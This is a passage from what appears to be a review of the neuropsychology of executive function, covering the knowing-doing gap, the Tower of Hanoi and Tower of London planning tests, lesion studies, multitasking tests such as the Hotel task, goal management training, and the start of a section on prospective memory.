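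Yuko Munakata and Benjamin Yerys argued in 2001 that the usual question, "Where do red things go in the color game?", is too easy. Rennie, Bull and Diamond explain that this question mentions only color, so the old rule does not apply, whereas a red truck belongs in one place by color and in another by shape. When Munakata and Yerys asked where the red truck went in the color game, the children made the same mistake in their answers as they did when sorting the cards. With the same conflict in both the question and the action, the gap between knowing and doing disappeared.

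*Why do children perseverate when they seem to know better* proposes that memory for a rule can be strong or weak. A weak memory is enough to answer a question when nothing competes with it, but overcoming an old rule requires a stronger one. If this is right, children who answer correctly but keep following the old rule know the new rule only weakly, rather than knowing it fully and failing to act on it.

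Kirkham, Cruess and Diamond (2003) describe an experiment that also supports this reading. Three-year-olds watched a puppet sort cards. They "corrected" the puppet when it properly switched to the new rule and said it was right when it kept to the old one, making the same mistake in judging the puppet that they made in their own sorting.

The gap between knowing a rule and acting on it doesn't always require an earlier rule. *Age-related asynchrony of knowledge and action* reports an experiment in which children aged 31 to 36 months received two rules together, for example one for vehicles and one for musical instruments. The two younger age groups were better at identifying which rule applied to an item than at sorting by it, while the 36-month-olds did equally well at both. But identifying the rule may have been the easier task, so this result doesn't refute Munakata and Yerys.

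Their objection applies to much of the adult evidence. "What do you do when you see a plus?" is easy to answer while sitting quietly between trials, when the rule doesn't have to compete with a stream of letters or with the side the person has been watching. A correct answer shows that the person still remembers the rule, but not that the memory is strong enough to control behavior. Duncan's own theory allows for this, since some rules in it are only weakly represented in the task model. To show that knowing a rule and acting on it are separate capacities, researchers would also want to find people who follow a new instruction they can't state. These experiments include no such cases.

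The objection is weaker where no other action competed directly with the neglected one. The instructions in the dot experiment gave people nothing else to do when a dot appeared, and they could have pressed the key while reading the letters aloud. Many still didn't press it, though they could state the rule afterwards. Adults also respond differently to correction. Many three-year-olds keep sorting wrongly after being told they are wrong, whereas every healthy adult in Duncan and Baddeley's experiments who received explicit feedback eventually followed the sign.

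The old clinical observations are still good evidence that patients can know a requirement without acting on it. Luria's patient said "I must raise my hand!" when the light was already on, and Baddeley's patient stated the rule while breaking it. Both spoke during the task, not in answer to an easy question in a quiet moment. Still, speaking may be easier than starting or stopping a movement, and a few anecdotes can't show how common such cases are.

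A researcher could settle much of this in healthy adults by stopping the letters just after the plus sign and asking which side to read next. If people who neglect the sign answered "right" but then kept reading from the left, the gap between knowing and doing would be real. If they answered "left", Munakata and Yerys's explanation would apply to adults too. Duncan and Baddeley came close to this test when they asked people after each trial which sign they had seen and which side they had watched, but they used the questions as prompts and reported only whether performance improved.

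## Planning and the Tower of London and Tower of Hanoi tests

In the letter-monitoring task, the experimenter tells people what to do at every point. Someone who wants dinner ready at seven has to work out the steps alone, which requires some idea of what each action will lead to before taking it. Goel, Grafman and colleagues (1997), in *A study of the performance of patients with frontal lobe lesions*, describe planning as finding a path from A to B by making mistakes in a mental model instead of in the world, and revising the plan until it seems good enough to carry out.

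Psychologists have mostly tested planning with two puzzles in which a person moves disks or beads between three pegs. Both are easy to score because they have simple rules, a definite end and a known best solution, but it is much less clear that a poor score means poor planning.

### The Tower of Hanoi

The Tower of Hanoi begins with disks stacked on one peg in order of size, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to rebuild the stack on another peg, moving one disk at a time from the top of a stack and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving three disks from peg A to peg C takes at least seven moves. The table lists the disks on each peg from top to bottom.

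| Move | Peg A | Peg B | Peg C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | small, medium, large | | |
| 1. Small to C | medium, large | | small |
| 2. Medium to B | large | medium | small |
| 3. Small to B | large | small, medium | |
| 4. Large to C | | small, medium | large |
| 5. Small to A | small | medium | large |
| 6. Medium to C | small | | medium, large |
| 7. Small to C | | | small, medium, large |

The large disk can't move to C until the other two are off it and C is empty. The small and medium disks therefore have to form a stack on B, which takes three moves. The large disk then moves to C in one move, and the other two are stacked on top of it in three more.

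The same reasoning works for any number of disks. To move n disks from A to C, move the top n − 1 to B, move the largest to C, and then move the n − 1 from B to C. This is a recursion, a procedure that solves a problem by applying itself to a smaller version of the same problem. If M(n) is the minimum number of moves for n disks, then

M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1.

In the Tower of Hanoi, one disk takes 1 move, two take 3, three take 7, four take 15 and five take 31. In general, n disks take M(n) = 2^n − 1 moves. No shorter solution exists, because the other n − 1 disks must be together on one peg when the largest disk first moves and again when it last moves.

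The third move in the table is the only one that reduces the number of disks on C, which is a natural measure of progress. After each of the seven moves, that number is 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 2 and 3. A player who has put the small disk on C must take it off again to solve the puzzle, because the large disk can't go on top of it.

### The Tower of London

Shallice introduced the Tower of London in 1982, using ideas from artificial intelligence to design a task that would depend heavily on planning. It has a red, a green and a blue bead, all the same size, and three pegs of different lengths, which hold one, two and three beads. The player sees a goal arrangement and has to reproduce it by moving one bead at a time.

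Suppose the tall peg holds the green bead with the red one on top, the middle peg holds the blue bead, and the short peg is empty. In the goal arrangement, red is on the tall peg, blue on the middle peg and green on the short peg. Only green is on the wrong peg, but red is on top of it. The player can solve the problem in three moves by putting red on top of blue, moving green to the short peg, and moving red back to the tall peg. A player who starts by putting red on the short peg has filled the place where green belongs, and will need at least four moves.

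The three beads can be arranged in only 36 ways (six ways to distribute them over the pegs, times six orders of the colors). The tester makes a problem harder by choosing a start and a goal that are further apart, usually between two and five moves, whereas testers usually lengthen the Tower of Hanoi by adding disks. The minimum number of moves is an imperfect guide to difficulty because some problems require more detours than others of the same length. A detour is a move that is essential but doesn't put a bead in its final place. When healthy adults solved a five-disk version, their errors and preparation times rose with the number of separate runs of detours.

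Testers usually take three measures from either puzzle: the number of moves beyond the minimum, the time before the first move, and the time after it. The time before the first move is supposed to reflect planning, because a person who works out the whole solution in advance will start late and then move quickly. The time after it is supposed to show how much thinking the person left for later. Both times also depend on how fast the person sees and moves, which brain damage often slows.

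### The first lesion studies

Shallice tested his model, in which well-learned routines can run by themselves but unfamiliar tasks need extra supervision. The model predicted that brain damage could impair performance on non-routine tasks while leaving routine ones intact. Patients with damage toward the front of the left hemisphere had a specific deficit on the Tower of London, and his further checks supported the view that the deficit was in planning.

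Adrian Owen and colleagues made a more detailed study in 1990, *Planning and spatial working memory following frontal lobe lesions in man*. They tested 26 patients who had had tissue surgically removed from one or both frontal lobes, and compared them with healthy people of similar age and IQ. Both groups did Tower of London problems on a computer. In a yoked control condition, the computer then replayed each person's own moves, one at a time, for them to copy. Copying took no planning, so Owen and colleagues could subtract the copying time from the solving time and treat the remainder as thinking time.

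The patients needed more moves than the healthy people. They were also slower in the yoked condition, where they only had to copy moves, so the researchers used those times to separate slow movement from slow thinking. After this correction, the patients' thinking time before the first move was normal, but their thinking time afterwards was significantly longer.

The patients might also have had trouble remembering a sequence of positions, so Owen and colleagues gave them a test of spatial span, in which boxes on a screen change color one after another and the person touches them in the same order. The patients were not significantly impaired. In a different test, they had to search boxes for hidden tokens without going back to boxes where they had already found one. They did badly on this test, partly because they searched less systematically.

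A normal delay before the first move doesn't prove that the patients planned normally. They may have thought for the usual time but come up with a worse plan, started with only half a plan, or made a good plan and failed to keep it in mind. The longer delays later on are compatible with all of these. Since the comparison group was healthy, the study can't show whether damage further back in the brain would have had the same effect.

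### Goal against subgoal in the Tower of Hanoi

In 1995, Vinod Goel and Jordan Grafman questioned whether the Tower of Hanoi measures planning. Their 20 patients with prefrontal damage did worse on it than 20 healthy people, but Goel and Grafman argued that looking ahead is neither necessary nor sufficient to solve the puzzle.

They thought it unnecessary because none of the strategies people used required it. A computer program can follow these strategies without searching several moves deep. One such strategy is to find the largest disk that isn't yet in place and, if another disk blocks it, to make moving that disk a subgoal. In the three-disk puzzle, the large disk has to go to C, so the medium disk has to go to B. To free the medium disk, the small disk has to go to C. After two moves the small disk is blocking C, and the same rule sends it to B.

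According to Goel and Grafman, looking ahead is not enough to solve the puzzle, because a person can look many moves ahead and still miss the necessary backward move. The overall goal is to get every disk onto the target peg, but the immediate subgoal is to clear that peg. They suggested that the patients had weak working memory and failed to suppress the overall goal when a subgoal conflicted with it. They criticized the test, but found the clinical evidence that the prefrontal cortex has a role in planning very compelling.

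Goel and Grafman showed that the Tower of Hanoi can be solved without searching through future positions, but people may plan in other ways. Someone who reasons from the large disk to the medium disk to the small one has worked out a series of steps before taking any of them, which most people would call planning. The argument that the puzzle doesn't require looking ahead therefore relies on a narrow definition of looking ahead. It also doesn't automatically apply to the Tower of London, which has no equally simple recursion.

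### Planning without a fixed answer

Most planning problems outside the laboratory have no predefined solution. The Tower of Hanoi specifies the starting position, the goal and the permitted moves, but someone designing a toy airplane must decide what to make it from, whether it should fly, and how to build it. Psychologists call such problems ill-structured, and Goel and colleagues suspected that they would reveal the difficulties clinicians describe.

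In one study, ten men with prefrontal damage, eight of them wounded in Vietnam, planned the finances of an imaginary young couple. The plan had to help the couple balance their budget, buy a house within two years, send their children to college in 15 to 20 years, and retire in 35. Ten healthy people did the same task. There was no time limit, the experimenter offered to do the arithmetic, and everyone talked aloud while working. Assistants who didn't know which transcripts came from patients then classified every statement.

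They distinguished structuring the problem (gathering and interpreting the information) from solving it. They divided solving into making a preliminary plan, refining it and settling the details. Other statements concerned the procedure or the person's own progress, so the shares below don't add up to 100%.

| Share of all statements | Healthy people | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Structuring the problem | 30.2% | 41.6% |
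| Solving it | 58.9% | 47.4% |
| – preliminary plan | 21.7% | 26.4% |
| – refinement | 19.4% | 14.1% |
| – details | 17.8% | 7.0% |

The healthy people actively worked on nearly all of the four goals, while the patients worked on 58% of them. Patients focused mostly on the immediate budget and gave less attention to goals further in the future. Only half of them considered raising the couple's income, compared with 90% of the healthy people. One patient, trying to eliminate the cost of housing, said, "I know a place that sells tents cheap," then withdrew the idea and couldn't think of another.

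From one statement to the next, the patients added, evaluated and elaborated ideas in almost the same proportions as everyone else. Their trouble showed only over minutes, in how they distributed their effort. They also stopped 11 minutes sooner on average, believing that their plans were complete, though a difference of that size could be chance. Fatigue is an unlikely reason, because they kept talking at a steady pace. Forgetting is also unlikely, because the goals stayed in front of them and the experimenter prompted them about each one.

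Goel and colleagues concluded that there was no single planning deficit. They proposed that the patients had trouble retrieving knowledge about long sequences of events, drawing general principles from particular cases, shifting between perspectives, and judging when a plan was good enough. All four difficulties would also cause problems in tasks that don't involve planning.

These results are suggestive, but the study was small and had no comparison group with damage elsewhere in the brain. The difference in how patients divided their effort between preliminary plan, refinement and details could be due to chance (P = 0.10). General ability may also explain part of the result. When the researchers split the patients by IQ, the five with higher scores, averaging 112, divided their effort between structuring and solving as the healthy people did. Most of the other differences remained, but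 they were no longer statistically significant with five patients in each half.

Goel and Grafman found a more striking example in the architect who had to retire because he could no longer produce designs. In *Role of the right prefrontal cortex in ill-structured planning* (2000), they describe asking him to redesign their laboratory space, and giving the same task to a healthy architect of similar age and education. The patient understood the task and called it very simple. He used his professional knowledge skillfully while working out what the space required. But he didn't begin a preliminary design until two thirds of the way through the session. He then produced three separate fragments, developed none of them, and never reached the details.

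So he had kept his architectural knowledge and understood what the client wanted, but he couldn't turn the requirements into a proposal, which is a large part of what people mean by planning.

### Where damage matters

Shallice linked the Tower of London to the left prefrontal cortex, but later studies of open-ended planning point to the right. Goel, Vartanian and colleagues (2013), in *Lesions to right prefrontal cortex impair real-world planning through premature commitments*, suggest that right-sided damage makes it harder to work with vague or abstract ideas, so patients settle on something concrete before exploring the possibilities. This doesn't obviously fit the architect, who started his design far too late. He and the hasty planners may have the same problem if both skip the stage when ideas are still easy to change, but a theory that can explain both delay and haste needs independent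 evidence.

Goel, Gossai and colleagues (2023), in *Right BA 10 lesions impair performance on real-world planning*, made the most direct comparison between open-ended planning and a tower test. They gave both to 56 Vietnam veterans with penetrating brain wounds and 14 healthy people. The open-ended tasks were to plan trips, one drawing on familiar knowledge and one on unfamiliar. The 18 veterans whose damage included the right frontal pole did worse than the healthy people at planning trips and approached the problem more concretely than the other participants, but they were not impaired on the tower test.

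Shallice proposed that patients fail because a task is new. In this study, everyone did better on the familiar trip, but unfamiliarity didn't hurt any group more than another. This counts against novelty as the main explanation, although planning a trip from familiar knowledge is still far from routine, so the familiar task may have needed nearly as much supervision.

A person who can solve a tower puzzle but can't plan a trip shows that the puzzle doesn't measure everything planning requires. This is only a single dissociation, though, and some patients do badly at both. The ten men in the financial planning study averaged 855 points on the Tower of Hanoi, while the healthy participants averaged 1,323. The five men with right-sided damage averaged 788, and the only one with purely left-sided damage scored 1,185. Shallice's result would suggest the opposite pattern, but one patient is too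 few to test it.

In *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions*, Holton, van Opheusden and colleagues (2025) studied a different area, low on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, not far from where EVR lost tissue. Ten patients with damage there, eight patients with damage elsewhere and 30 healthy people played 40 games of Four-in-a-Row against a computer. Players take turns placing pieces on a four-by-nine board, and the first to get four in a line wins. There are about 12 million billion possible positions before the game ends, so nobody can plan by considering them all.

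The researchers fitted a computer model to each person's moves. The model rates positions using simple features, such as three pieces in a row, and explores the most promising moves first. From the fitted model, they estimated how many moves ahead the person planned, how well the person judged positions, and how often the person overlooked a relevant feature. These estimates are more informative than a tower score because they distinguish a player who fails to think ahead from one who fails to notice what is already on the board.

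The patients with ventromedial damage played worse than both other groups. They planned fewer moves ahead and tended to overlook features. Thirty such patients took a simpler test with pairs of choices and a short horizon. Holton and colleagues found no difference between the groups on this test, but they also found little evidence that anyone was planning. A simple task can fail to reveal a planning impairment if healthy people don't plan in it either.

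The estimates of depth depend on the model being roughly right about how people play. The patient groups were small, and most of the damage came from bleeding around the brain, so the problem with strokes and arteries may apply here too. The healthy people played online alone, while the patients had a researcher on the telephone, which should have helped them if it had any effect.

### Planning, working memory or inhibition

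If a patient takes twelve moves to solve a seven-move problem, the obvious explanation is a bad plan. The lesion studies don't rule this out for the Tower of London. But the best evidence for it would be an abnormality specific to the moment when people plan, and Owen and colleagues found that patients' thinking time was normal at that point.

The patient may instead have lost track of the subgoals, since anyone who reasons backward from the largest disk has to remember a chain of them while acting on the last. In 2001 Goel, David Pullara and Grafman built a program that solved the Tower of Hanoi about as well as 20 healthy people, and then made the contents of its working memory fade faster. Its performance then resembled that of 20 patients, including how their gap from healthy people varied with the difficulty of the problem. This shows that fading memory could be enough to cause the deficit,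 but not that it does, since a program with some other fault might match the scores too. Owen's patients had a normal spatial span, but this is weaker evidence against the explanation than it seems, because repeating a sequence is easier than keeping one up to date while solving a problem, and the same patients failed the token search.

If inhibition fails, the patient can't suppress the urge to leave a disk on the target peg. Patients should then have more trouble with a problem that requires a backward move than with one that doesn't, even when both have the same minimum number of moves. But poor memory could cause the same trouble, because a patient who only half remembers a subgoal is more likely to follow the goal visible on the screen. Munakata and Yerys similarly thought that children kept sorting cards by an old rule because they remembered the new one only weakly. The patient may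 also never have seen why the backward move was necessary, and so never have formed the subgoal.

Working memory and the conflict between goals probably explain poor performance on the Tower of Hanoi better than a loss of planning alone. A planning deficit is more plausible for the Tower of London, but the number of extra moves can't identify it. Neither test isolates a planning capacity. A poor score shows that someone has trouble with an unfamiliar problem of several steps, and a clinician can learn more by looking at where the errors occur than by counting them. A good score doesn't guarantee that someone can plan outside the test, since the veterans who solved the towers couldn't plan a trip. People may also fail to follow a good plan. The three patients in Shallice and Burgess's *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man* (1991) had severe difficulty getting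 through a handful of fairly simple tasks in 15 to 30 minutes.

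## Following a plan when several goals compete for time

Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio, who published EVR's case in 1985, report that after his operation others considered him a malingerer because he scored so well on tests. They compared him with patients whose damage was higher on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, or on the outer surface, and found that these patients did not have the changes in motivation and social behavior seen in EVR.

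EVR's case doesn't show why he spent hours on a simple task. He might have planned it badly, or planned it well and then drifted from the plan. Newstead and colleagues note that the gap between knowing and doing can extend to a whole course of action, which suggests that he drifted. Observing his daily life can't settle the question, because he sets his own goals and rules there. Settling it requires a test with several easy tasks, too little time, and no one to say when to switch between them.

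Shallice and Burgess designed two such tests. In the Six Elements test, the patient has 15 minutes to divide among six tasks and may switch between them at any time, within some rules about task order and the use of time. The Multiple Errands test took place in a shopping street near the National Hospital in London. The patient had to buy a few things, such as a brown loaf, find out some information, and be at a particular place at a set time, while spending as little money as possible and following several other rules. The difficulty lies in fitting in all the steps, since each is easy on its own.

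The three patients in *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man* had head injuries that involved the prefrontal cortex. All three scored well on tests of perception, language and intelligence, and two of them also did well on a variety of other frontal tests. Yet all three did badly on both new tests, typically by spending too long on one task. On the Six Elements test, every extra minute on one task leaves less time for the other five, so this error hurts performance however good the work is.

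Shallice and Burgess ruled out two explanations for this: that the patients had forgotten what they were supposed to do, and that they did not care. The typical error, working at one task for too long, also fits badly with weak motivation, because someone who doesn't care is more likely to stop early. Shallice and Burgess proposed instead that the patients could not reactivate an intention after a delay when nothing in front of them signaled it.

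*Strategy application disorder* (Burgess, 2000) uses its title as the name for the wider pattern of normal test scores alongside absent-mindedness and bad planning in everyday life. The definition covers both bad planning and failure to follow a plan. A total score on the Six Elements test also doesn't distinguish the two, because a patient who visits only three of the six tasks may have planned to visit only three.

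### Scoring each stage separately

Burgess and colleagues (2000), in *The cognitive and neuroanatomical correlates of multitasking*, dealt with this problem by scoring each stage of a single test separately. They gave the test to 60 people with well-defined brain lesions and 60 controls of similar age and IQ. "Multitasking" here means switching between tasks in a limited time, as a cook does, rather than doing two things at once.

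Logie, Trawley and Law, in *Multitasking*, describe the procedure, known as the Greenwich test. It has three manual tasks: sorting beads, sorting tangled lines on paper, and building with a plastic construction set. Items of one color are worth more, so a good strategy is to go for those in each task. The researchers measured how well people learned the rules, how well they planned, whether they followed the plan and the rules, whether they could afterwards say what they had done, and whether they still remembered the rules. Different lesions affected different stages:

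| Site of damage | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (the upper outer surface) | Planning |
| Left areas 8, 9 and especially 10, toward the inner surface and the pole | Breaking rules and failing to switch tasks |
| Around the left anterior cingulate | Remembering the rules after a delay |
| Left posterior cingulate, and the fibers that join the hemispheres at the back | Every stage except planning |

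Patients who broke the rules and stayed too long on a task could still plan. This is the most direct evidence that making a plan and following it are different abilities. The scores for both come from the same people using the same materials, so poor eyesight or a misunderstanding about the beads should have harmed their planning too.

The evidence for the other half of the dissociation is less secure. Planning deficits appeared only after damage to the right dorsolateral cortex, and the study did not link damage there to rule-breaking or failure to switch. But finding no link is weaker evidence than finding that those patients followed their plans normally. Burgess and colleagues also had only one measure of planning. The sites in the table are only approximate because the study had 60 people, far fewer than Mah and colleagues called for.

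The researchers then fitted a structural equation model, a statistical technique that infers underlying abilities from correlations among scores. The three abilities in the model were memory for the rules, planning, and prospective memory (remembering to carry out an intention after a delay). Planning and prospective memory both depended on memory for the rules, which makes sense because people can't plan around a rule they never learned. According to Logie and colleagues, planning did not contribute reliably to the model, and Burgess's team kept it in partly because of the patients with right dorsolateral damage. The quality of a plan may matter very little in this test, because the three tasks can be done in any order.

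Order matters more in a set of errands. Logie and colleagues had 165 students write down the order in which they meant to do eight errands, then run them in eight minutes in a computer model of a four-storey building. The experimenter took away the list and the plan, and students could start only once they could recall every errand. Students who kept to their plan scored higher than those who changed it, whether the plan was efficient or poor.

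Even in healthy people, following a plan affects performance in a way that the plan's quality doesn't explain. But the students chose whether to change their plans, and some may have done so because things were already going badly. The study only partly supports Burgess's three abilities. Memory, spatial working memory and a measure of planning on the move all helped to predict the students' scores, but a separate test of prospective memory did not.

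An abstract in *First Brazilian Symposium of Frontotemporal Lobar Degeneration* provides a smaller piece of evidence. Patients with left frontal damage failed a version of the Six Elements test mainly by breaking its rules rather than by choosing a bad strategy. This agrees with Burgess and colleagues, but these patients also did badly on verbal fluency and Trail Making, so they had trouble with more than following a plan.

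Researchers disagree more about the location of the critical damage. *The role of Area 10 (BA10) in human multitasking* reports that only patients whose damage included area 10 did badly at multitasking, and that the deficit grew with the amount of damage to the outer side of the right area 10. Burgess and colleagues had found the left side critical. *The role of rostral prefrontal cortex in prospective memory* describes such patients as struggling in situations that allow several ways to behave, don't show what to do or when, and require switching between tasks. Preparing a meal has all three features.

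### The Hotel task and the effect of a tone

The Hotel task, which Tom Manly and colleagues used in 2002, puts the Six Elements test into a more realistic setting. Smith, Pinasco and colleagues (2022), in *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions*, used a shorter version in which the patient imagines being at a job interview in a hotel and has nine minutes to try three jobs, such as putting name tags in alphabetical order and sorting invoices by vendor. No one could finish any of the jobs in that time. The instructions are to do some of each job and to spend as long on each as possible. A clock on the table faces away from the patient, who may turn it around at any time.

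The ideal is to spend 180 seconds on each job. If the patient spends t₁, t₂ and t₃ seconds on them, the score is

D = |t₁ − 180| + |t₂ − 180| + |t₃ − 180|.

Someone who divides the nine minutes equally among the three jobs scores 0. Someone who spends all of it on the first job scores 360 + 180 + 180 = 720, and someone who splits it equally between two jobs and never reaches the third scores 90 + 90 + 180 = 360. The quality of the sorting doesn't affect the score. In Smith and colleagues' study, the healthy people averaged 158 and the patients 335, so a typical patient did about as badly as someone who never reaches one of the three jobs.

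Manly's team tested whether a reminder would help. *Resistance to the impact of interruptions during multitasking by healthy adults* (Law, Logie and colleagues, 2004) reports that ten patients with head injuries did better on the test when brief tones sounded at unpredictable moments. The tones carried no information about the task, so the patients must already have known what to do and needed only a prompt to think of it. This result is hard to reconcile with a loss of memory for the rules or an inability to plan.

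The experimenters had told the patients to use the tones as reminders to consider what they were doing and what their overall goals were. Law and colleagues point out that the tones might not have helped without this instruction. They add that the patients did not simply change tasks whenever they heard a tone, which suggests that they were reconsidering what to do.

Breaking a patient's absorption in a task may not be enough to improve their multitasking. Law and colleagues gave seven patients with dysexecutive syndrome and 14 healthy people four tasks to do in ten minutes, and interrupted them twice for a minute to write down the names of pictured objects. The patients multitasked clearly worse than the healthy people, but the interruptions made no difference to either group. The researchers had thought the patients might do worse when interrupted, and concluded that coping with an outside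 demand may be a different ability from deciding for oneself to switch. With seven patients, they could easily have missed a modest effect in either direction.

Smith and colleagues also built interruptions into the Hotel task. After every seven items, the patient came to a sheet that required a small extra action, such as pointing to a window. The patients still divided their time badly. There was no version without interruptions for comparison, so the sheets may have helped a little. But pointing to a window is a poor reminder if reminders work by bringing the whole goal back to mind.

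### Training people to stop and check

Ian Robertson developed goal management training in 1996 from Duncan's theory of goal neglect. It tries to teach patients to give themselves the reminder. The training has five steps:

1. Stop, and turn your attention to what you are doing.
2. Define the main task.
3. List the steps.
4. Learn the steps.
5. Check whether what you are doing matches the goal, and if it doesn't, go back to the first step.

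*Rehabilitation of executive functioning* (Levine, Robertson and colleagues, 2000) reports the first randomized trial of the training, with 30 people who had had head injuries three to four years earlier. Half received an hour of the training, while the other half spent the hour on mirror-reversed reading and drawing. Before and after, everyone did three kinds of paper task: marking words in a text according to three rules, classifying people by age and sex, and answering questions about a seating plan.

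The training significantly affected accuracy on two of the three tasks. On the text task, the trained patients made about as many errors as before, while the comparison group made more. On the classification task, the trained patients made substantially fewer errors, while the comparison group did not. Both groups improved equally on the seating plan. The published F statistics imply that the type of training accounted for about 19% of the variation in how much errors changed on the text task, and about 17% on the classification task. These effects are fairly large, but the estimates are very uncertain because each group had only 15 people.

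The classification task is better evidence than the other two tasks, because the training session had included those two. The trained patients also worked more slowly afterwards. Levine and colleagues take this as a sign of greater care. They may be right, but then part of the benefit could come from being told to slow down. All the testing took place on the day of the training, so the trial can't show that anything changed at home. The same paper describes one woman recovering from encephalitis who became better at preparing meals after a longer course of training.

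Later trials ran longer and gave mixed results. *A Naturalistic Intervention to Promote Executive Functions in Primary School Children* summarizes one by Tornås and colleagues, in which 33 adults with lasting brain injuries had the training and 37 attended educational lectures. From the fourth session on, participants received text messages saying "STOP", much like Manly's tones. The trained group improved on tasks that require control of attention and complained less about their executive problems. These effects were strongest six months later.

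A trial with children found no such advantage. In *Rehabilitation of executive function in chronic paediatric brain injury*, 38 children aged 10 to 17 received an adapted version of the training. Another 38 attended a workshop about the brain, with the same number of sessions and the same telephone support. *Cognitive rehabilitation in paediatric acquired brain injury* reports that after six months both groups had improved to a similar degree on questionnaires about daily life. Parents and children from half the families answered again after two years, and the groups still did not differ.

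People with psychosis have had the training too. *A randomized controlled trial of Goal Management Training for executive functioning* compared 39 who were trained with 42 on a waiting list. The trained group reported greater improvement in executive functioning, with an effect size of r = .37, or about 14% of the variance. But participants knew whether they had been trained, which can easily affect answers to a questionnaire. Both groups improved on objective tests.

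*Characteristics of goal-setting tools in adult rehabilitation* counted six randomized trials of the training, more than for any other tool in the review. The training seems to help some adults, but the children's trial suggests that part of the benefit may come from regular contact with an interested professional. Even if the training clearly worked, we would learn little about which ability had failed, because it covers planning (listing the steps), memory (learning them) and following through (stopping and checking). Manly's tones are more informative because they gave no help with the plan.

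### Whether lifelike tests fail because they have many parts

Smith and colleagues doubt that the Hotel task and tests like it measure any particular ability. They think such tests detect brain damage well simply because they have so many parts. A cook can ruin a dinner by misreading the clock, working slowly, losing track of a pan or misjudging what the guests would like. Suppose a test depends on ten processes, and a lesion has an independent 5% chance of damaging each. The chance that it damages at least one is then 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Many patients would fail, for different reasons, and failing one such test would not predict failing another.

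To examine this, the researchers gave the Hotel task and two other tests to 32 patients with strokes, tumors and other localized brain damage, and to 30 healthy people. In the Situations test, people read short stories about everyday life and chose the best of three answers to questions about them. In the Switch Time test, they judged either a picture or a word, depending on which corners of a small square were rounded. To measure how hard it was for people to break out of what they had been doing, the researchers compared how long they took to respond to a change of task after 12 trials of the same kind and after four.

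| | Patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel: deviation from the ideal times | 335 s | 158 s |
| Situations: wrong answers | 17% | 12% |
| Situations: time per correct answer | 10.5 s | 7.0 s |
| Switch Time: extra delay after a long run | 0.66 s | 0.00 s |

All four differences were statistically significant, and they remained so after the researchers adjusted for fluid intelligence. The researchers also tested how the patients' scores on these four measures and on errors in the Switch Time test correlated with one another. Only one of the ten correlations was significant: patients who answered slowly in the Situations test tended to show a longer delay in the Switch Time test (r = .43).

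The deficits also could not be traced to one part of the brain. The researchers had thought that damage to the default mode network might explain them. This set of regions becomes more active when people's minds wander or they think about themselves, and it may also help them keep track of the wider situation. The amount of damage there was almost unrelated to any of the scores. Damage to the multiple-demand network did not significantly predict the scores either, although it did predict lower fluid intelligence (r = −.53), so the method could detect an effect of damage. The six patients who did worst overall for their level of intelligence had lesions scattered across the brain.

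Doing two things at once may be different from dividing time between several goals. Blini and colleagues (2025) found that stroke patients whose performance dropped when they had to do two things at once tended to have damage to the multiple-demand network.

Smith and colleagues make a good case that lifelike tests do not all measure one general ability to cope with "real life". Their case against a more specific ability to follow a plan is weaker, because only the Hotel task required people to follow a plan. In the Situations test, the story stays on the screen and people only have to choose an answer about what someone should do, which patients like EVR can often say. In the Switch Time test, a cue shows when to switch, whereas in the Hotel task people have to think of switching themselves. If following a plan were a separate ability, we would expect low correlations between these three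 tests.

The sample also matters, because Smith and colleagues excluded people with traumatic brain injuries, which all three patients in the 1991 report had. With 32 patients, the estimates are rough. The correlation between the Hotel score and speed in the Situations test was .31, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to .6.

A poor total score on the Six Elements or Hotel task means that a patient is likely to have trouble in daily life, but clinicians can't tell why from the score alone. In Burgess's study, patients with damage near the left posterior cingulate had problems at nearly every stage, starting with learning the rules. Their total scores would not have distinguished them from patients who planned normally and then broke the rules. The claim that area 10 is the critical region also looks less certain. Burgess and colleagues located the critical region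 on the left, while a later study located it on the right. Among the 14 patients in Smith's sample with purely frontal damage, those who did worst had lesions in various parts of the frontal lobe, though 14 patients are too few to rule area 10 out.

Two findings still support separating planning from following a plan, and neither depends on a total score. Some patients planned normally but then broke the rules or failed to switch tasks, and some did better when a tone prompted them to think about their goals. These findings don't show that following a plan is a single process. Someone dividing nine minutes among three jobs has to keep track of the time, remember the rule about trying everything, leave a job that is going well, and remember to do so without a cue.

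## Prospective memory, or acting on an intention after a delay

Shallice and Burgess proposed that their patients could not bring an intention back to mind without a signal. This is hard to check with tests that also require people to plan and divide their time. A cleaner test gives people a single intention to act on after a delay, and something else to do in the meantime.

Such a test measures prospective memory, which can fail at several points. Suppose that the man with guests at seven has to take the bread out of the oven at twenty to seven. He has to get through five stages:

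1. Form the intention.
2. Retain it while he cooks the other dishes.
3. Notice that the moment has come.
4. Retrieve the intention.
5. Act on it, which means breaking off what he is doing.

A person can notice a cue without remembering what he intended to do when it appeared. He might look at the clock, see that it is twenty to seven, and think only that his guests are due soon.

His intention to take the bread out is time-based, so he has to remember to look at the clock. If he meant to take it out when a timer rang, the intention would be event-based, and the ringing might remind him.

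Researchers also distinguish remembering that there is something to do now (the prospective component) from remembering what it is (the retrospective component). *Strategic offloading of delayed intentions into the external environment* illustrates the difference with two reminders. A knot in a handkerchief reminds its owner that there is something to do, but not what it is. A written note records the details, but helps only if its owner remembers to look at it.

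### The standard laboratory task

Gilles Einstein and Mark McDaniel introduced the standard task in 1990. People work at an ongoing task, such as deciding whether strings of letters are words, and have to press a special key if a rare cue appears. In an example from *Structural Correlates of Commission Errors in Prospective Memory* (Scullin, 2020), the cue is the word "dancer" and the key is Q. In an ordinary memory test, the experimenter's question prompts people to search their memory, but here they have to remember the key unprompted while deciding whether "dancer" is a word. The experimenter can ask them afterwards what the instruction was, to separate those who forgot it from those who remembered it but didn't press the key when the cue appeared.

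The task has a second measure. If people watch for the cue, and watching takes attention, they should do the ongoing task more slowly. Researchers therefore calculate

cost = average response time with the intention − average response time without it.

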